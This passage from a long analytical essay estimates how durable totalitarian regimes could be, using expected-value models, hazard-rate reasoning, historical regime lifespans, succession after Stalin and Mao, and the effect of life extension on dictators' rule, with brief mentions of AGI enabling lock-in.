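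Weighting these by their probabilities gives about +940,000 and −5 million, for a total of roughly −4 million. The regime is therefore worse than extinction in expectation, even though there is a 99% chance that it would be much better.

With s = v, the 1% chance makes hardly any difference. The ordinary regime is worth almost a million good years. The durable one is at the threshold and worth zero, because people can expect as many good years after it as bad years under it. The total is about +990,000. For the 1% chance to make the total negative, a bad year would have to be more than about 200 times as bad as a good year is good.

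The result also depends on the chance that the regime is of the durable kind. With s = 1,000v, that chance must be at least about 0.19% for the regime to be worse than extinction. Greater durability would lower this threshold, but only to about 0.095% even if the durable kind could never fall, because background risk limits how long anything can last.

Small chances can also work in favour of survival. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that background risk can cancel the huge value of the future only if there is almost no chance of reducing that risk to nearly zero. In the example with s = 1,000v, suppose a recovered civilisation has a 1% chance of becoming a thousand times safer, with a risk of one in a billion per year. The expected good future grows from one million years to about eleven million, and the total rises from roughly −4 million to +6 million.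 Anyone who counts a 1% chance of near-permanent tyranny should also count a 1% chance of a near-permanent good future, and the ranking can depend on which of these chances is larger.

Tarsney worries about reasoning of this kind. He finds that the case for focusing on the far future can rest on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and he notes that philosophers haven't agreed on how to avoid that. A 1% chance is far from minuscule, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely losses. The worry becomes stronger if the chance is one in a billion and only an enormous s keeps it relevant. (Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, ignores the size of the chance altogether.)

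The lifespans of past regimes can help to estimate the ordinary hazard rate, but they provide little evidence about how likely the durable kind is, because no such regime has ever existed. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed set of values for at least millions of years. If that is right, the chance of a durable regime isn't zero. But technical feasibility doesn't settle whether anyone would build such institutions, whether they would control the world, or whether their values would be terrible.

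People living under the regime would gradually learn which kind they faced. If it lasted a century, the chance that it was the durable kind would rise from 1% to about 7%. After 230 years the chance would be about 50%, and after 300 years about 80%. As Ord explains, when something has a constant but unknown hazard rate, each year it survives is evidence against the higher rates, so its expected remaining lifetime grows even though it hasn't become any stronger. Hook's fear that a communist world would never end would therefore have seemed better founded with each generation the regime survived.

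In one of Ord's cases, the unknown rate of collapse is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The chance of lasting beyond a given time then shrinks only in inverse proportion to that time, and the expected lifespan is infinite. If the maximum rate is 10% per year, a regime has about a 1% chance of lasting more than a thousand years and about a one in 100,000 chance of lasting more than a million. The infinite expected lifespan depends on rates arbitrarily close to zero being possible. If the rate of collapse from some cause can never fall below 0.01% per year, the expected duration can't exceed 10,000 years, however uncertain people are about the other causes.

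### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime might also become more durable by using its time in power to find ways to extend it. MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. He imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very probable that they will stay in power for ten years. During those years they find ways to stay for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. They therefore don't need a plan for permanent rule at the start.

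In a simple version of this, the regime's terms last 10, 20, 40 years and so on. The regime is sure to complete its first term, and at the end of each term it has a chance q of winning the next. Its expected duration in years is 10 + 20q + 40q² + ..., with each item 2q times the one before. If q is below 0.5, this adds up to 10/(1 − 2q) years, which is 50 years at q = 0.4 and 500 years at q = 0.49. If q is 0.5 or more, the items don't shrink and the sum is infinite.

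Despite this, the regime is certain to end for any q below 1, because it will eventually fail to win another term. At q = 0.5, half of these regimes last only ten years and three quarters end within thirty. As in Ord's case, the infinite average comes from a few that last extraordinarily long.

The expected duration becomes finite once we include a background risk that civilisation itself ends. The last column of the table gives the expected number of years under the regime if that risk is one in a million per year.

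| Chance of renewal (q) | Expected duration without background risk | Chance of lasting over a million years without background risk | Expected years under the regime with background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 years | 1 in 2.3 million | about 48 |
| 0.49 | 500 years | 1 in 91,000 | about 136 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 1 in 66,000 | about 157 |
| 0.6 | infinite | 1 in 3,500 | about 880 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 19% | about 204,000 |

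As q rises from 0.49 to 0.5, the expected duration without background risk jumps from 500 years to infinity. With background risk included, the time people could expect to spend under the regime rises only from about 136 years to 157.

These figures also show when such a regime would be worse than extinction. If recovery is certain, people can expect a million more years, each either under the regime or good. If s = 1,000v, the regime is worse than extinction once they can expect to spend more than about 999 of those years under it, which happens at around q = 0.61. If s = v, the threshold is half a million years, which requires a q of about 0.96. An infinite expected duration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a regime to be worse than extinction. It isn't necessary because a regime with a constant hazard rate can be worse than extinction even though its expected duration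 is finite.

MacAskill's example seems to involve a high q, since he describes the leaders as very likely to keep power each time. A constant q is already a demanding assumption. Because every term is twice as long as the last, the regime must halve its yearly hazard rate each term, despite threats that its leaders cannot foresee. At q = 0.9, the rate is about 1% in the years before the first renewal. By the tenth term, which lasts more than five thousand years, it has to be about 0.002%.

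If its leaders could do even better than that, the regime might never fail. Suppose the chance of failing to win another term starts at 10% and halves each time. The chance that the regime never fails is then about 81%, leaving aside anything that destroys civilisation. This agrees with the point in Ord's paper that something has some chance of lasting for ever if its hazard rate falls fast enough as it ages. With a constant q, the hazard rate is roughly inversely proportional to the regime's age, so it falls just too slowly for that.

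MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to rule indefinitely, and that lock-in escape velocity is probably achievable already, given how likely he considers AGI to be within years or decades. In the model's terms, he is saying that the leaders' early terms could last long enough for them to obtain technology that raises q. How worrying this is depends on whether such technology would deal with every serious cause of collapse or only those its designers anticipated. Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, observed that the scenario also seems to hold the rulers' motives constant. Over terms of thousands of years, each new group of rulers would have to want to keep the regime as it was.

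## How long totalitarian regimes have lasted

Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. In *What the Future Holds*, he argued that if the cause is inherent, totalitarianism probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk. If twentieth-century regimes were just unlucky, later ones could learn from their mistakes and prolong their rule indefinitely.

The table lists five of the main cases, with durations counted to December 2026. It separates the time until a regime relaxed its hold on people's lives from the time until it lost power.

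| Regime | Took power | Years until control eased | Years until it lost power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | January 1933 | 12 | 12 | Allied armies conquered Germany by May 1945 |
| Soviet Union | November 1917 | 35 | 74 | Stalin's successors ended the mass terror after he died in 1953; the state broke up in December 1991 |
| Khmer Rouge (Cambodia) | April 1975 | under 4 | under 4 | Vietnam invaded and took the capital in January 1979 |
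| Maoist China | October 1949 | 27 | 77 so far | Mao died in September 1976 and his successors relaxed control; the Communist Party still rules |
| North Korea | September 1948 | 78 so far | 78 so far | The Kim family still rules, and control has not eased to a comparable degree |

80,000 Hours gives 79 years for Soviet rule, but November 1917 to December 1991 is 74 years. Some of the other figures depend on judgement. For example, a historian who thinks Soviet rule became totalitarian only around 1929, when Stalin began to force peasants onto collective farms, would count 24 years instead of 35.

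80,000 Hours writes that totalitarian regimes have "all inevitably succumbed" to outside forces, internal resistance or gradual changes in values. North Korea is a counterexample, as the same article says the Kim dynasty had been in power for 76 years as of 2024.

Of the two regimes that fell to foreign armies, Germany had attacked most of the countries that defeated it, and the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly raided Vietnam. Hitler could have won with better luck, but if regimes of this kind tend to attack stronger neighbours, their short lifespans are partly their own doing.

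### Falling and softening

Of the three regimes Caplan discussed, only Nazi Germany fell while still at its most brutal. The Soviet Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese party has kept it for 50 years since Mao's.

The median lifespan of the five totalitarian regimes is 27 years if softening counts as an ending, and 74 years if only a loss of power does. Neither median will change however long the North Korean regime and the Chinese Communist Party stay in power, but an average would keep rising.

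A totalitarian regime can become better than extinction by softening, because life under it can stop being worse than not existing while the same party stays in power. China since Mao is the clearest example. CNAS's *Autocracy's Advance and Democracy's Decline* (2019), congressional testimony by the political scientist Andrea Kendall-Taylor, cites a World Bank figure that more than 800 million Chinese people have escaped poverty since 1978. They still can't vote the party out, but few people would say their lives are worse than no life at all.

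A party that softens can harden again, because it still has the police, the files and the monopoly on power. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (2026) that China has moved some way in that direction. Many people hoped that Xi Jinping would be a reformer when he took over in 2012, he writes, but Xi made himself something close to an emperor. In the model from the previous section, the possibility of hardening again adds to the relapse rate and makes softening a less secure recovery than the fall of the regime.

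Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer if later rulers had been as ruthless as the founders. John Alcorn, a reader of his blog, summarised that view in an exchange that Caplan reproduced in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, and asked why successors so often lost their nerve. If most successors soften their rule, this is arguably an inherent weakness of totalitarianism, even though each of them could have chosen otherwise. But power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, without comparable softening, so the tendency isn't universal.

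### How long other autocracies last

Five cases are too few for reliable statistics. Larger datasets exist, but they cover autocracies in general, few of which were totalitarian.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. A regime ends when it loses an election and lets the winner take office, when a different group removes it by force, or when insiders change the basic rules about who can lead. By this definition, the Soviet regime did not end when it softened under Khrushchev.

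The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes, in which officers rule collectively, and personalist regimes, in which one person has wide discretion, lasted a median of eight years. In any given year, about 13% of military regimes failed, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

The end of a regime may not free a country's people, because another autocracy often takes over. Iran went straight from the Shah's monarchy to clerical rule in 1979, which Geddes and her co-authors count as two regimes within one unbroken period of autocracy. By one of the measures they compare, the median unbroken period lasted 28 years, twice as long as the median regime.

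More than half of the breakdowns led to a new autocracy. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that ended through force, such as a coup, an uprising or an invasion, gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other differences between these countries, so force may not be the cause. A new autocracy can also be a great improvement on the old one. The government that Vietnam installed in Cambodia was a one-party dictatorship, but it did not kill a quarter of the population, as the Khmer Rouge had.

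The dataset has no category for totalitarian regimes, because it classifies autocracies by who holds power, not by how much the state controls people's lives. Such control might make a regime last longer. Kotkin says that a state that controls jobs, housing and schooling can make people serve it even if they detest it. He thinks this control gives opponents fewer weaknesses to exploit than the regime's need for money or its reliance on the security police. If he is right, the 14-year median underestimates how long totalitarian regimes tend to last.

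### Regimes that begin in revolution

A regime's origins also affect how long it lasts. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) studied all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. These regimes averaged nearly 40 years in power, compared with 15 for the others, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*. About 71% of the revolutionary regimes survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the others.

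The explanation is that revolutionaries make enemies by seizing property, attacking religions or trying to export their revolution, and this provokes civil wars and invasions. Some regimes don't survive. In those that do, the leaders have learned to stick together, the army and police are strong and loyal, and the war has usually destroyed any organisation that could have led an opposition.

Only twenty regimes since 1900 meet the definition of a revolutionary regime. They include the Soviet, Chinese and Cambodian regimes in the table above, and some that were never totalitarian, such as the party that ruled Mexico for most of the twentieth century. The Nazis don't qualify because they took power through existing institutions. North Korea doesn't qualify either, because the Soviet army put Kim Il-sung in charge. Its regime has still been long-lived, so revolution isn't the only route to a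 lasting regime.

If this explanation is right, part of the durability comes from having dangerous enemies, which a regime that ruled the whole world would no longer have. It might still have a loyal army and a cohesive party from the struggle that brought it to power, but it's unclear how long these would last without a threat.

### Whether autocracies now last longer

Estimates suggest that autocracies have become more durable. CNAS testimony puts their typical lifespan at 14 years for 1946 to 1989 and 20 years since the Cold War, and describes this as nearly a doubling, though the increase is only 43%. Democracy Digest reports a later estimate by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright that shows a larger rise, from around ten years for 1946 to 2000 to nearly 25 years since then.

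Part of the increase may come from including older regimes in the estimates. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright published their estimate in 2020, when no regime founded since 2000 could have lasted 25 years, so their figure must include regimes from before 2000. Many of those had already survived the wave of collapses around 1990 and were probably more durable than average, so their longevity is weak evidence that a new dictatorship would last as long.

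Personalist regimes have also become more common, rising from 23% of dictatorships in 1988 to 40% in 2019, according to CNAS. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* includes China and North Korea among them. Since personalist regimes have tended to be short-lived, this trend should have shortened the typical dictatorship's lifespan, unless today's strongmen are better at keeping power than earlier ones, as the Kims clearly are.

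Autocracy has become more widespread. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population. These totals don't show how long such regimes last, because a country that became autocratic last year counts the same as one that has been autocratic for seventy years.

### Whether states grow fragile with age

Modern records cover too short a period to show what happens to a regime after its first century, but records of premodern states cover much more time. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues studied 324 premodern states using survival analysis, which researchers also use to study how people's risk of death changes with age.

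One study found that the risk of a state ending rose over roughly its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. The risk rose much more slowly than it does for humans, whose risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, with 291 states, gave similar results. An earlier study of 42 empires found that age had no effect.

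Scheffer and his colleagues found that the risk of a state ending rose with its age for two centuries, which challenges the idea that a regime's survival is a sign of its staying power. As the previous section described, if a regime's hazard rate is constant but unknown, each year it survives is evidence that the rate is low. In a mixed group of states, the most fragile tend to disappear first, which by itself would make the risk among the survivors fall over time. For the risk to rise instead, many of the states must have become more fragile as they aged, by enough to outweigh the early loss of the weakest.

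None of the five totalitarian regimes reached its hundredth year, so if they followed the same pattern, they never left the period of rising risk. Whether they followed it depends on what caused the ageing, which is uncertain. Suggested causes include growing inequality, conflict among elites and environmental damage, any of which could affect a totalitarian state.

A risk that levels off can still be high. The average premodern state lasted about 200 years. If, for illustration, an old state had a constant 0.5% chance of ending each year, it would have only about a 0.7% chance of lasting another thousand years. But the end of a premodern state could mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government and writing. Some of these endings would have left ordinary people under much the same rule.

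### What past forecasters expected

People who lived alongside totalitarian regimes also tried to predict how long they would last, and their record is mixed.

George Orwell made one of the better predictions in a 1946 essay, where he wrote that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish, because slavery could no longer support a stable society. The essay was about James Burnham, an American writer who had forecast that a few giant states run by managers would divide the world, and who had expected Germany to win the Second World War. Orwell complained that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening at the time would continue, and attributed this habit to a worship of power.

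The Soviet Union held contested elections before it dissolved, so Orwell was broadly right, but his forecast was very hard to prove wrong because he set no deadline. His reason also looks doubtful, because the regime lasted more than thirty years after it released most of its camp prisoners. Three years after the essay, he published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose three tyrannical superstates seem unshakeable, though he called the book a warning and not a prediction.

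The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski expected totalitarian regimes to last much longer. Their *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956) became the standard account of how such regimes work. They thought a successful revolution from within was very unlikely, and that the regimes would probably keep becoming more total, though more slowly. In February 1956, Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech to the Soviet party congress, and the Soviet regime was already well into softening. Brzezinski later changed his mind, and his book *The Grand Failure*, published months before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, forecast the end of communism.

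In 1979, the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued in the magazine *Commentary* that right-wing autocracies sometimes turn into democracies, but that no communist country had ever done so. She saw nothing in the century's history to suggest that totalitarian regimes would transform themselves. She was right about the past, and the evidence looked substantial, since communist parties had by then ruled for a total of close to 500 years, counting each country separately. If those years had been independent trials, the absence of any democratisation would have implied, with 95% confidence, that a communist country had less than about a 0.6% chance of becoming a democracy in any given year.

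At that rate, people would have expected about one communist country to democratise over the next twelve years. Geddes and colleagues count 16 such countries in 1988. Within a few years, five of them, including the Soviet Union, had ceased to exist and Afghanistan had collapsed into rule by warlords. Of the other ten, five became democracies and five kept their old regimes.

The calculation fails because the years were not independent. Most of Eastern Europe's communist governments relied on the Soviet army, and once Gorbachev made clear that he wouldn't send it, they fell within months of each other, including East Germany's. A long run of stability across many countries can be weak evidence if it all depends on the same support. Likewise, a world regime's thousands of provinces might stay quiet for centuries, but if they all depended on one army, that would be little more informative than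 the stability of a single country.

Many other people shared Kirkpatrick's view. According to a commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, communism seemed so entrenched that many in the West thought they should accept it as permanent. But Kotkin writes that authoritarian regimes last much longer than observers generally expect, though they can also collapse suddenly. It is easy to overestimate or underestimate how long a regime will last, because one that is about to fall can look much the same from outside as one that will last another fifty years.

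### What the record can support

The five cases allow a rough estimate of the hazard rate. Three of the regimes have fallen in about 245 combined years of rule, or about 1.2% per year, which implies an expected duration of roughly 80 years. If softening also counts as an ending, there have been four endings in about 156 years, or 2.6% per year, which implies an expected duration of about 39 years.

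These estimates are very imprecise because they are based on only three falls. A standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.25% to 3.6%, so the expected duration could be from 28 to 400 years. Even 400 years is well below the 1,000-year threshold in the earlier example, where civilisation has a 0.1% chance of ending each year. But if a bad year is ten times as bad as a good year is good, that threshold drops to 100 years, and we can't rule out from the record a regime that lasts longer than that.

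The interval also assumes that the hazard rate is constant and that a future regime would be much like the past ones. A much more durable kind could easily be absent from a sample of five. If one in ten totalitarian regimes could last forever, there would still be a 59% chance that a random five would include none of them. Two of these five are still in power, so nobody can yet say whether either will last forever.

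The evidence is also limited because totalitarianism is so recent. If the Bolsheviks founded the first totalitarian regime in 1917, the oldest possible one would be only 109 years old. 80,000 Hours observes that no one has entrenched an oppressive regime in unchanging form for more than about a century, but that would be true even if totalitarian regimes were almost indestructible.

The most serious gap is that no regime has ever ruled the world. Every regime in the table had foreign rivals, and foreign invasions ended two of the three that fell. Removing those two endings from the estimate leaves one fall in 245 years, which is too little to base a forecast on.

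Historians might look for a substitute among ancient states that had little contact with equals. Tim Worstall, commenting on Caplan's post at Econlib (2005), suggested Egypt, which he thought lasted thousands of years because nothing outside pushed it to change. But ancient Egypt had about thirty dynasties and several long periods of divided rule, so it would count as many regimes under Geddes and colleagues' definition. It also had rivals, and the Hyksos, Assyrians and Persians each conquered all or part of it.

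## Succession and foreign rivals, and what life extension or a world state would change

Foreign armies destroyed two of the five totalitarian regimes in the table above, and two others softened after Stalin and Mao died. These cases suggest that a lasting tyranny might need a ruler who doesn't die and a world without foreign armies. Caplan reached much the same conclusion by asking why successors stop believing in the cause.

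### Caplan's dilemma

In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan argues that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. The founder usually believes in the cause and will do terrible things for it. The regime stays totalitarian after his death only if the next rulers are willing to do them too, so it has to protect their faith. The simplest way would be to stop them learning how people live elsewhere, but a regime with richer and freer rivals would then fall dangerously behind. To keep up, it has to let some of its brightest people, including some who will later run the country, study foreign science and industry, and they can see that foreigners live better.

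The tsars had a similar problem before totalitarianism existed. As Kotkin explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they needed engineers to build a modern army but didn't want educated people to have their own ideas about whether Russia should be an autocracy.

Caplan told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*, that the Soviet Union could have carried on as it was, but its leaders lost faith in their system. He had put it more bluntly in a blog post, writing that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power" (Caplan, 2010). He thought Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have stayed in charge by murdering a few million people, beginning with active dissidents and eventually reaching anyone who had ever visited the West.

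A reader of that post asked how a man without such ruthlessness could rise to the top of a system that should have filtered him out. Caplan's later exchange with readers, in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, suggests some reasons. One reader, KevinDC, argued that a founder kills or sidelines everyone nearly as ruthless as he is, so only milder people are left to succeed him. Caplan added that revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to the top, whereas an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations.

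Neither explanation involves foreigners, so if these explanations are right, the later rulers of a world state would also tend to be milder than its founders, even if they had never heard of a better way to live. This weakens Caplan's dilemma as a reason to fear world government.

Softening totalitarian rule may also be less risky than Gorbachev's fate suggests. According to Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. Most of it served to turn normal, self-interested people into willing servants. A careerist who has no wish to remake human nature can therefore give up most of the terror and keep his job, as China's rulers did after 1976, whereas Gorbachev gave up much more than that.

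### What changed after Stalin and Mao

In the usual account, the reformers Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping defeated the hardliners after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks individual leaders matter a lot. He points out that within weeks of Stalin's death, the Soviet government adopted policies that Stalin would have shot people for suggesting. He also thinks China was amazingly lucky to get a pragmatist like Deng after Mao instead of another fanatic, and wonders whether Mao's young militants, the Red Guards, had destroyed Deng's revolutionary faith by crippling his son.

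In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Joseph Torigian, who wrote a book on the two power struggles, disputes the usual account. He says many party leaders in both countries felt they could never let such a disaster happen again. In China, even Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, agreed that the party needed drastic change. Deng later justified pushing Hua out by claiming that Hua had opposed reform.

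Deng and Hua's real dispute was over who deserved to lead. Deng had joined the revolution much earlier, had helped win one of its decisive battles and had the army's support. While Hua was abroad, Deng met dozens of people in his effort to remove him. Hua was popular because he consulted his colleagues, but popularity didn't decide such contests. Hua didn't fight back because he thought another power struggle would damage the party.

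Khrushchev won in a similar way. In 1957 most members of the party's ruling committee tried to remove him, accusing him of making himself a dictator, an accusation Torigian thinks was right. The secret police supported Khrushchev, and their files documented his opponents' part in Stalin's crimes, in which he had also taken part. He passed the files to the defence minister, the war hero Georgy Zhukov, who used them to denounce those opponents before the larger Central Committee.

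What happened in 1953 is consistent with this. Three weeks after Stalin's death, the government announced the first big amnesty, which freed more than a million prisoners. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, initiated it.

If almost everyone near the top wanted the terror to stop, the softening was less accidental than Caplan believes. Stalin and Mao had terrorised their own colleagues, which gave the survivors a strong reason to end the terror whatever they thought of the West. Torigian also describes Khrushchev and Deng as true believers who thought taking power was good for the revolution. So a regime might keep its heirs faithful and still soften, because a believer can decide that mass terror harms the cause.

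A change of leader can also make things worse, as when Lenin died in 1924 and Stalin replaced him. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that when Stalin and Mao died, the practices of totalitarian rule stopped but its institutions remained. Xi Jinping could therefore revive those practices step by step. He purged rivals through an anti-corruption campaign, clamped down on social media and made himself the party's "core" leader. Mass detentions in Xinjiang and crackdowns on Hong Kong and private business followed. Pei thinks China now meets at least four or five of his half-dozen criteria for totalitarianism.

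Each succession could therefore bring a milder ruler or a harsher one. Ending ageing would remove both possibilities and keep a mild ruler in place as well as a cruel one. But a regime that starts with someone like Stalin or Mao has much more room to improve than to get worse.

### What usually follows a dictator's death

Most autocratic regimes survive their leader's death. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) looks at all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76% (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Good Authority, 2016). After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

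*When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) quotes their explanation that a leader who dies in office is one his followers had chosen not to overthrow. These followers owe their privileges to the system, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, after 25 years as president, power passed smoothly to his prime minister, even though the constitution gave it to the chairman of the Senate.

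Regimes that depend on one person are more fragile. Among regimes without a strong party or military, 22% collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with such institutions. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that a personalist leader who has ruled for 20 years is most likely to leave power by dying, and that about 80% of personalist regimes survive their leader's death.

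Only about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, and 70% of those were replaced by another autocracy, so roughly three of the 79 deaths quickly led to democracy.

Comparing a leader's death with coups and revolts understates its effect, because people who remove a leader by force often mean to remove the regime as well. It is fairer to compare it with an ordinary year. The 14-year median lifespan that Geddes and colleagues found implies that about 5% of autocracies fall in a typical year, if the risk is constant. After a leader's death, 13% fell within a year, more than twice that rate. Over five years the difference almost disappears, because 24% of these regimes fell and a 5% yearly risk would predict about 23%. But leaders who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Their regimes were probably more stable than most,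 so 24% may still be more than would have fallen if the leader had lived.

Assassinations provide a better test of whether the individual matters, because luck often decides if the target survives. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. According to Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008), 59 of the 298 attempts succeeded. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) reports that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an attempt if its autocrat died than if he survived. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect. So it matters whether a particular autocrat lives, though a sudden killing may unsettle a regime more than the death of an old man whose colleagues have had years to prepare.

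None of these figures measure softening. Stalin and Mao both died during the period Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied, and both deaths count as stability because the same party stayed in power. For a comparison with extinction, the softening that followed could matter more than anything the study recorded.

### How much longer ageless dictators would rule

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that if nobody aged, the average dictator would rule for only four more years, an increase of about a third from about 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the result as a reason to doubt that ageing has been a major source of change. As Sandberg explained to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to a database of political leaders. This is a standard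 way to estimate how a factor such as age changes the yearly chance of an event, in this case losing power. He then used the model to simulate authoritarian leaders who don't age.

The increase is small because relatively few dictators die of natural causes. Sandberg says most lose power to the dangerous people they surround themselves with. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because he ages.

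Ending ageing would have a limited effect because dictators also lose power in other ways. Suppose they have a 10% chance of leaving power each year, with natural death accounting for two percentage points, so that they rule for ten years on average. If ageing ended and nothing else changed, the yearly chance would fall to 8% and the average rule would lengthen to 12.5 years. By the same arithmetic, Sandberg's increase from 12 years to 16 implies that ageing causes about a quarter of exits. For rule to average 1,000 years, the remaining chance of losing power each year would have to fall from about 6% to 0.1%.

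Some of that remaining risk might even rise, because a deputy of 50 can wait for a ruler of 75 to die but has no reason to wait if the ruler will never grow old.

Caplan says that Stalin had a research programme meant to make himself immortal. In 2018, 65 years after Stalin's death, Caplan gave an 80% probability that Stalin would still be in power if the programme had worked. If Stalin's risk of losing power had been the same every year, this would imply an annual risk of about 0.34% and an expected duration of roughly 290 years. By contrast, Sandberg's average risk would give a ruler less than a 2% chance of lasting those 65 years.

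When Wiblin raised Sandberg's result, Caplan replied that he couldn't see it applying to hard-core totalitarians, under whom anyone who voices the slightest criticism expects to die. He could think of only one ruler among those he had discussed who outlived his regime, Pol Pot of the Khmer Rouge. Hitler's regime did last until his death, and for little more than a week after it, but he killed himself because he had lost the war, so eternal youth would not have saved him.

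Caplan has a point about the average, though. A participant in the EA Forum discussion of *Against immortality* found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because perhaps 2% of dictators could work out how to keep firm control for 1,000 years or more, and the data might be too sparse to show this.

Suppose 98% of dictators are like those in the example above, and the other 2% are so secure that they have only a 0.1% yearly chance of losing power other than by natural death. While rulers age, the secure ones stay in power for about 48 years and barely raise the overall average, which is 10.8 years. Without ageing, they stay for an average of 1,000 years, and the overall average triples to about 32. A statistical model could easily fail to show this effect, because every ruler in the data was mortal. Kim Il-sung had ruled North Korea for almost 46 years when he died in 1994, and nobody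 knows how much longer he would have ruled if he had lived.

Average tenure may be the wrong thing to measure. If totalitarian control ends because regimes soften after their founders die, then a few extra years for the typical general or party boss matter much less than whether a Stalin or a Mao would ever leave. The five regimes give a rough idea of how much that could matter. They had four endings in 156 years, for an expected duration of 39 years. Two of the four were softenings after a leader's death. If ageless founders had prevented both, and foreign conquest had continued at the same rate, the expected duration would have doubled to 78 years.

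Life extension might also keep the people around the founder alive. Caplan thinks that after a successful revolution, prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, whom Econlib quotes, argued more broadly that a longer life makes sense for each individual but can harm society, because the replacement of one generation by the next is extremely important.

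### The actual state of life extension

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Putin and Xi, both aged 72, discussing life extension through interpreters. Putin talked about repeated organ transplants, and Xi mentioned predictions that people might live to 150 this century. In *To them, ageing is a technical problem*, Krotoski (2025) describes the exchange as part of a wider movement of rich and powerful people who no longer regard death as inevitable.

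So far no treatment comes close to what they described. Sandberg said in 2018 that interventions against ageing were starting to work really well in the laboratory but would take a long time to reach patients. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* is more sceptical. It predicts that its readers will very likely not live to see people become virtually immortal, and that the scientists now working on such therapies won't truly deliver on the field's bold promises. Even if a treatment that lengthened human life by 50% existed today, proving it worked would take at least 50 years. A dictator might take it without waiting for proof, but he would be risking an untested drug.

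Politicians already tend to live longer than other people. University of Oxford's *New study finds that politicians typically enjoy longer lives than general populations* (2022) describes data on more than 57,500 politicians from 11 countries, and in some of those countries their life expectancy at 45 was about seven years higher than the public's. Even small gains can be terrible when a dictator gets them, since ten more years of Mao could have meant ten more years of Maoism for over 900 million people. But they don't make a regime close to permanent. That would take an end to ageing, which AGI might help to achieve, or rule by AI systems that don't age.

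### Defeat, comparison and flight

Foreign rivals can conquer a regime, show its people a better way to live, or take in those who leave. Conquest ended Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge and the Aztec empire, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites as a state that lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. But a regime may not need to rule the world to be safe from invasion. Caplan argues that once Stalin had nuclear weapons, nothing in the outside world could have made him do anything, and notes that Pol Pot had none. A world state would remove the threat of invasion, but that threat is already small for a tyranny with nuclear weapons.

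Comparison with foreign rivals weakens a totalitarian regime by undermining belief in its system. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are generally uncreative and at best maintain the living standards they inherit, so they look worse every year next to a free country that is growing. *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (Popov, 2014) opens with Lenin's claim that labour productivity matters most for the victory of a new social system. By that standard, any Soviet official who had visited a Western factory in the 1980s could tell that the Soviet system was losing.

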